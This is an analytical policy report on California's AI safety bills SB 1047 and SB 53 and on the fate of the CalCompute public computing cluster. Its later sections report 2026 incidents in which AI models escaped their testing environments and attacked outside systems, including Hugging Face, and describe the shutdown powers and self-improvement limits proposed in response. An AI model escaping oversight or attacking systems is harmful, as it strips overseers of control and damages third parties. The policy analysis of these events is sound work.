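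Most of the growth came from groups concerned with privacy, children and the conduct of technology companies. Many of them had already campaigned against social media companies, so ESCAA's comparison between AI and social media would have made sense to them. But Encode, which began as a youth organization, or Common Sense Media, which had been on the SB 53 list since July, could have recruited these groups as easily as ESCAA could.

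### What they wrote about public computing

Letters show what an organization chose to emphasize, but staff usually print only a few of them. Secure AI Project's joint letter with technology-equity groups, which the committee printed in July 2025, is the clearest case of safety advocates promoting CalCompute. The groups called the computing cluster a "groundbreaking effort" that would help academics and smaller start-ups. This praise came after four longer arguments for the safety and whistleblower provisions, each based on the report from Newsom's working group.

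In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had also mentioned "leveling the playing field for academics and startups," but only in a single clause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, warned that private donations to CalCompute would probably come from the companies the bill regulated, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The institute said this could give those companies influence over the project and later regulation. It wanted limits on donors and priority for public money.

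That analysis also quoted ESCAA at length on market concentration, in defense of the pricing rule that Wiener later removed. In their June summary of the case for SB 1047, the Assembly committee's staff quoted the other two sponsors and a coalition of labs and start-ups, but not ESCAA. In September 2025 they quoted only one supporting letter, from Anthropic.

Wiener used the economic provisions to promote SB 1047. According to a CalMatters transcript, he told a hearing that the bill was "not just about safety" and described CalCompute and transparent pricing as ways to spread innovation. He evidently thought this would help, but his remarks aren't evidence that it persuaded anyone.

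At least one group liked the bills' public computing plan, CalCompute, but not enough to accept the regulation that came with it. Chamber of Progress commended CalCompute in its 2024 letter against SB 1047. The next year it asked legislators to oppose SB 53 "based on its recent amendments," which had added the safety duties.

Even supporters seldom mentioned CalCompute when they praised SB 53. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements released by Senator Scott Wiener's office in September 2025, described the CalCompute cluster in its introduction, but none of the eight people quoted named it. The head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, came closest by saying the bill "democratizes AI." The others talked mainly about risk, transparency and trust.

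### Whether it changed votes

A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, and SB 1047 received 48. The alliance decided the outcome only if at least eight of those members would have withheld their votes without it. SB 53 received 59 votes, so at least 19 members would have had to withhold theirs. Democrats held large majorities in both houses, and the letters and vote totals don't show that this many members cared about CalCompute.

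Republicans were the more obvious votes to gain, but CalCompute did not win over Republicans Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) lists all three as not voting on SB 1047. They also did not vote on another AI bill at the same hearing, so they may have objected to AI regulation in general.

The Senate passed SB 53 unanimously before Wiener added the safety rules and 29–8 afterward, which suggests that public computing was uncontroversial and that regulation lost votes. But opposition in the Senate also grew during SB 1047's passage, from one vote to nine, while Wiener was weakening that bill's safety duties. Some of the increase in 2025 may likewise have come from months of lobbying.

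The unanimous vote also doesn't show that CalCompute could win votes for a bill's other provisions. A senator can support a public cluster on its own and still oppose a bill that includes it, as Lofgren and Eshoo did from Congress.

### What the polls measured

ESCAA cited a national YouGov survey to show public support for SB 1047. In it, 80 percent of voters thought Newsom should sign the bill. Most of those voters lived outside California and could not vote for or against him or the state's legislators. Economic Security Project, ESCAA's parent organization, paid for the survey and supported the bill.

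A poll of Californians found lower support for the bill, with 62 percent in favor and 25 percent opposed, but the result is more useful because supporters and opponents of the bill had agreed on the wording of the question. That agreement removes the most common reason to distrust an advocacy poll, although respondents may still have been hearing about the bill for the first time.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, commissioned its own poll and got nearly the opposite result, with 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. The poll question described a new state agency and possible fines of tens of millions of dollars for start-ups. This was misleading because the bill's cost thresholds excluded most start-ups.

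Support was 34 percentage points lower in the Chamber's poll than in the poll with agreed wording. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that many people had no firm opinion and were reacting to the description they were given.

Each poll measured support for the bill as a whole, so none can show how much of that support came from CalCompute, or whether people found an argument about corporate power more convincing than one about biological weapons. The 2023 Vanderbilt poll found strong support for a public cloud on its own, but it was conducted before either bill existed. Adding a popular proposal to a safety bill would not necessarily make the bill more popular. If most people who liked the public cloud already supported the safety rules, CalCompute would add very little support.

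Public support also did not stop Newsom from vetoing SB 1047. In the fairest of the three polls, more than twice as many Californians supported the bill as opposed it.

### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted passages from Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, and his objections in them all concerned regulation. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model without considering whether the setting was risky. He did not object to a public cluster in these passages or suggest that it gave him a reason to sign.

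When Newsom signed SB 53, his office listed the CalCompute consortium among the law's provisions, under the heading of innovation, so the plan had some value to him as part of the announcement. He said the law balanced public protection with the growth of the industry, and his office presented it as a response to his working group. Neither explanation depends on public computing. CalCompute was also in the bill he vetoed, so it was clearly not enough to win him over.

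SB 53's lighter duties are the simplest explanation for the change. The bill relied mainly on disclosure. It also created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, as Senator Scott Wiener's office emphasized while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

Newsom's stated objections only partly fit this explanation. SB 53 still left out the smaller models he had worried about, and trade groups reminded legislators of this, quoting his veto message in July and his working group in September. He may have minded this omission less in a law that required disclosure than in one that seemed to promise control, or he may have had reasons in 2024 that he did not state publicly.

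The working group gave Newsom another reason to sign. He had appointed its leaders after vetoing SB 1047, and rejecting a bill based on their advice would have been awkward. But their report endorsed no particular bill, and both supporters and opponents cited it. The Assembly committee added mandatory audits to SB 53 in July 2025 partly because the report favored independent assessment of AI models. Wiener had removed them by September, giving priority to reducing the burden on companies over following the experts' advice.

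Anthropic had given SB 1047 only measured approval, but it urged the legislature to pass SB 53, writing that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." Newsom could now point to a leading developer that was willing to accept the law. In its letter, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic gave only the safety and whistleblower provisions as reasons for its support and did not mention CalCompute.

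Business opposition also fell. The number of organizations opposed outright dropped from 19 for SB 1047 in June 2024 to five for SB 53 in September 2025, while the number opposed unless amended rose from two to four. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments to SB 53, so the 2025 count may be too high or too low. Still, insurers, fuel retailers and other businesses outside AI development had opposed SB 1047 but did not oppose SB 53.

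These explanations overlap. Wiener weakened the duties partly to reduce opposition, and the lighter bill was easier for Anthropic to endorse. The working group gave him and Newsom a respectable reason to settle on disclosure. Lighter duties probably mattered most, because they help explain both Anthropic's position and why the industry was less vocal in opposing the bill. The economic-justice group co-sponsored both bills, so its sponsorship doesn't by itself explain their different outcomes.

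### How to find out whether the alliance helped

Both bills had the support of an alliance between safety and economic-justice groups, and both passed the legislature by large majorities. The governor vetoed the first and signed the second. The alliance may have made both bills somewhat more popular in the legislature, had no effect, or lost a few votes from members who disliked a state-owned cluster. The results don't show which, because they would look much the same in each case.

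New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill without the pairing, allows a rough comparison. It also required safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, and it passed both houses of the legislature in 2025 without a plan for public computing. Democrats control both states' legislatures, so the pairing was probably not necessary to pass this kind of law. However, New York was already building Empire AI under separate legislation, so its lawmakers had less reason to put public computing in a safety bill.

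Legislators' accounts would be more direct evidence, since a member who had doubts about SB 1047 could say whether ESCAA, a union or CalCompute changed their mind. Accounts from before the vote would be more reliable than memories, because politicians have reason to present their motives more favorably afterward. The full set of letters would also help, particularly those from the Labor Federation and the University of California. If these two organizations supported SB 53 mainly because of CalCompute, then public computing brought in two influential supporters that the safety groups might not have won over alone.

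A poll could test the claim about public support fairly cheaply. A pollster would describe the safety rules to one group and the same rules plus CalCompute to another, then compare support. A third group could hear the safety rules presented as a check on corporate power. With 500 people in each group and support near 62 percent, two groups would need to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. CalCompute's effect could easily be smaller than that, so a useful test would need several thousand people.

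## What happened to public computing after SB 53 became law

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Teri Olle said in an Economic Security Project statement that California now had "an investment in the computing power" for AI that would serve the public. No money had been invested under the law yet, since even planning CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, depended on a later appropriation. By December 2026 the cluster was still a proposal. An independent group was planning it, and GovOps had recommended using it to test advanced AI models.

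### The missing appropriation

CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, was dropped from California's 2026 budget in the governor's May revision, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). After that, GovOps did not assemble the consortium it was supposed to form to plan the cluster.

The state budget left out CalCompute, but the CalCompute section is still in the Government Code and would take effect if the legislature funded it later.

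The legislature often amends a budget after passing it, and it had another chance to fund CalCompute on September 1, 2026, when it passed AB 113, which changed more than a hundred spending items. The bill's text, the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), lists Item 0511-002-0001 among them, and the prefix 0511 belongs to GovOps. But the list identifies items only by number, so it doesn't show whether the change gave CalCompute any money.

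Later events suggest that CalCompute remained unfunded. An appropriation in September would have required GovOps to form the consortium described in the law. Instead, the agency was recommending a new source of money for CalCompute in November, and in December the director of the independent group still explained the group's role by citing the omission in May. CalCompute may have received a small sum for planning, but nothing GovOps or the group did that autumn suggests that it did.

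California was also spending money on private AI services during this period. Newsom announced a contract in June that gives state agencies access to Anthropic's Claude assistant at half price, StateScoop reported. The contract does not replace CalCompute, since an office worker who needs help with a document has different needs from a researcher who wants to train a model. But it is much easier for a state to buy an existing service than to build a public one. Claude can help an agency within weeks, while CalCompute would need a plan, a site, chips and staff before anyone could use it.

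### A consortium outside the law

After the omission, a group that had already been working with GovOps decided to form a consortium itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," Daniel Romo, the consortium's director, told StateScoop. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities, including Stanford and the University of Southern California, and outside organizations such as New York's Empire AI.

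The group calls itself CalCompute, also the name of the cluster it wants the state to build. It is the coalition behind the California Compute website, and its partners include Encode and the Economic Security Project. In a donation appeal on the funding site Manifund, the group describes itself as a nonprofit and a coalition, and says it is "not a government agency."

The shared name makes it easy to confuse this group with the consortium in SB 53.

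| | Consortium described in SB 53 | Independent consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The Secretary of Government Operations, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee | The group itself |
| Members | 14, including three from labor organizations | Researchers from seven California universities, with outside organizations such as Empire AI |
| Authority | State law, once the legislature provides money | GovOps' informal approval |
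| Report | GovOps submits it to the legislature | The group plans to deliver its own |

GovOps could not have made the independent group the official one by approving it, because the agency's secretary does not choose all of the official group's members. Unions may take part in the independent group's work but are not guaranteed a place in it.

The appeal's claim that the group has a "mandate" to change the field is therefore too strong, because SB 53 gave that task to a body that does not yet exist. The group does have people who are willing to do the work, and an agency that will let them do it.

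The appeal asked for about $13,700: $10,000 to rent computing power and $3,700 for AI language models to help with research and writing. Narechania and Sitaraman put the price of an H100 chip at $40,000, so $10,000 would buy a quarter of one. The money was meant for a report and some related research, so the amount doesn't indicate what CalCompute would cost, but it does show how little support the planning had a year after SB 53 became law.

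### The report due on January 1, 2027

An official list of reports that state agencies must submit to the legislature includes the CalCompute report as *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, with GovOps as the responsible agency. In August 2026 the entry showed the deadline but no filing. It does not mention the law's funding condition.

The independent group is trying to meet the deadline anyway. Its plan divides the law's seven subjects into three phases. The first, which the group meant to finish in September 2026, covers California's existing computing resources and the cost of adding to them. The second, set for October, covers how to run CalCompute and decide who may use it. The third, set for December, covers workers, partnerships and the needs of public agencies.

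The group intends to work out when owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them, and how to form partnerships without becoming dependent on private suppliers again. Both questions are central to ESCAA's argument for a public option. If renting turns out to be much cheaper at the scale California can afford, the state will have to choose between a larger service on Amazon's or Microsoft's machines and a smaller one that it controls. SB 53 favors the smaller service by requiring a "fully owned and hosted" platform, but the legislature could change that requirement.

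Romo told StateScoop that the report would show which institutions and communities have computing capacity, which need more, and how they might share it. He also hopes to keep the map up to date afterward, a role the official consortium would not have.

GovOps could pass on a finished report and legislators could use it, although it would not strictly be the one the law describes. Legislators would have reason to check its figures, because the group says it exists to advocate for public computing as well as to study it, and it counts "generating momentum" for funding among its measures of success. A group that wants the state to build a cluster may be too hopeful about the cost or the demand. The official consortium would also have included supporters of the project, probably from the University of California, but its other members would have had different interests.

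### A new use for CalCompute

GovOps returned to CalCompute in November 2026 as part of a plan for AI safety. The plan grew out of incidents that summer in which AI models broke out of testing environments and attacked outside systems. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety measures. The order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

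Newsom convened four experts to advise GovOps: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. His office listed no affiliation with ESCAA or the safety sponsors for any of them. GovOps published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16, and Newsom announced it two days later.

The report's main recommendations are much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,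 Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Newsom presented the report as a blueprint for legislation, so none of this was yet law.

CalCompute has a supporting role in the plan. StateScoop reported that GovOps wants a publicly owned and operated cluster where independent researchers could test advanced models, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. This connects public computing directly to catastrophic risk, a connection ESCAA seldom claimed. The first version of SB 1047 had given the cluster a similar purpose.

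A public cluster like CalCompute would solve only part of the problem of outside testing. To run a model on it, researchers would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They could start right away with models whose weights are openly available. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most advanced models private, so outsiders can usually test those models only through a service the company controls. The state would have to require or negotiate deeper access. If companies did hand over their weights, CalCompute would need very strong security, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

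### Paying for it with a surcharge

GovOps also suggested that the state could fund CalCompute by adding a surcharge to the fees developers would pay independent organizations to verify the safety of their models.

If companies had to pay for CalCompute, the project would no longer depend entirely on the state budget, where it competes for money with schools, health care and everything else. But the companies may oppose it, and it could lose the easy acceptance that helped it survive the changes to SB 53.

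The surcharge does address the Future of Life Institute's earlier worry about private donations. A company that dislikes a researcher's findings can threaten to stop donating, but it can't withhold a compulsory charge. It could still lobby the legislature to lower the rate.

How much a surcharge would raise depends on a market that barely exists. The Next Web (2026) reported that the research group METR used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That figure covers a single incident and leaves out staff time, so it is only a rough guide to what verification might cost. A 10 percent surcharge on a fee of that size would raise $40,000, about enough for one H100. To raise the $400 million that New York and its partners originally committed to Empire AI, California would need to collect the surcharge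 on 10,000 such fees, totaling $4 billion.

A higher rate would raise more money, as would frequent and expensive checks on every large developer. Even so, the surcharge looks better suited to funding a modest testing facility, or part of the running costs of a larger cluster, than to building a public alternative to Amazon's cloud. The money would also take time to arrive. The state has until the start of 2028 to certify the organizations that would collect the fees, and developers may not pay many fees until the legislature makes verification compulsory.

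### Testing and wider access

The November plan keeps public ownership and the goal of giving researchers outside the companies serious computing power. According to StateScoop, it gives much less prominence to the groups ESCAA had emphasized most, such as start-ups and scientists working on medicine or climate change. Climate scientists might still get time on the cluster, but GovOps' case for building it does not depend on them.

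Romo supports the recommendations, especially those on transparency and independent testing. But he told StateScoop that safety oversight was "such a small aspect of what we're talking about," and that communities needed "some kind of sense of control over the private companies." His consortium wants the public to have a say in how the technology develops, and wants computing power for universities, nonprofits and community groups that can't afford commercial services.

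Testing and wider access could compete for the same machines. A cluster that charges developers to pay for testing will face pressure to put testing first, which could leave little time for anyone else if the cluster is small. California could reduce the conflict by reserving a share of the machines for each purpose, or by using the surcharge for testing and general tax money for wider access. The second arrangement would be fairer to developers, but the access program would again depend on the budget process, which left it out in May.

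A reasonable argument for starting with testing is that it gives legislators who are worried about AI an immediate reason to fund CalCompute, and the state could later open the cluster to more people. But a facility designed for safety researchers might never acquire the staff or simple procedures that a small nonprofit would need. The January report could help by estimating demand from each group before the state decides what to build.

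### Safety law after SB 53

The safety half of SB 53 moved faster because it needed no appropriation, and its duties took effect in 2026. By November, policy researchers had begun to examine how the state was carrying them out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treated California's choices as important for AI governance around the world. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's first working group on AI, contributed to the report.

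Attorney General Rob Bonta was monitoring compliance with SB 53. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that his office sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of failing to secure and monitor its tests that summer. Bonta said experimental models had escaped the company's control and breached Hugging Face and other systems. The suit also alleges that OpenAI was slow to disclose what had happened, the kind of delay SB 53's reporting deadlines are meant to prevent.

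Lawmakers also restored some of what Wiener had given up. SB 53 became law without independent audits, but in September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. It requires GovOps to certify independent verification organizations, which would assess AI systems for safety risks, by January 1, 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on both.

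GovOps is responsible for certifying the verifiers under SB 813 and for planning CalCompute under SB 53. Governor Newsom ordered it to hurry with the certification, but it had no money to plan CalCompute. Safety incidents explain much of the difference, because they made independent checks seem more urgent than researchers' shortage of computing power. The safety sponsors had lobbied for such checks for years, but the incidents may have done more to persuade Newsom.

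### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more ambitious safety bill. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require leading developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also limit the share of computing power a company can use for recursive self-improvement, and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest.

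Focal News described the limits slightly differently in two articles. The first described caps that the Office of Emergency Services would review every quarter. A day later, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described powers that the office could use only after certain findings about the pace of AI development. Those powers could include requiring companies to devote a percentage of their computing power to reducing risk.

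McNerney proposed a temporary pause on the development of self-improving AI and a separate measure to have outside evaluators continuously oversee AI development. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the legislation introduced that day also covered safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. If the legislature required evaluations on this scale, it would also create more fees for GovOps' proposed surcharge. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still unclear.

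The first Focal News article names Bonta, Encode and Secure AI Project as the sponsors of Becker's bill, and quotes Leonie Kessler of Secure AI Project supporting it. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* also links the attorney general to the bill. But Senator Josh Becker's official announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, names no sponsors. The complete list therefore depends on one local news report, published the day the bill was introduced.

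ESCAA's absence from that list is weak evidence of a break with the safety groups. Groups decide on sponsorship bill by bill, and more can join later. Published descriptions of Becker's bill include no public computing program, so ESCAA would have had less reason to help write it. The wider relationship also continued in September 2026, when Economic Security Project Action, ESCAA's national affiliate, joined Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in urging the US Senate to adopt binding safety standards and let states go further.

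ESCAA wanted the public to own some computing power so that a few companies would not control all of it. Becker's bill also concerns computing power, but it would leave ownership as it is and restrict what the largest developers can do with the computing power they use. This would limit those companies directly, which a small public cluster could not do, but it would not give anyone else access to the machines.

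### ESCAA's competition bills

ESCAA had more success with economic legislation outside the alliance. In October 2025, Newsom signed AB 325, the bill on algorithmic price fixing that ESCAA had promoted alongside SB 53. The law prohibits companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for price-fixing claims to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

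AB 325 took effect in January 2026 and did not depend on a new public institution. It shows that ESCAA's campaigns could contribute to binding limits on business conduct, even though SB 1047's pricing rule had failed. But the two measures dealt with different problems. AB 325 can help a tenant whose landlord uses the same rent-setting software as competing landlords, but it does not require a cloud company to offer every AI developer the same terms.

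The COMPETE Act, a 2026 antimonopoly bill, was closer to ESCAA's concerns about the AI industry. California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, deals chiefly with agreements between companies, so it works better against cartels than against a dominant company acting alone. The COMPETE Act was meant to cover single companies too. That matters for AI because a cloud provider can favor its own models over a customer's without conspiring with anyone.
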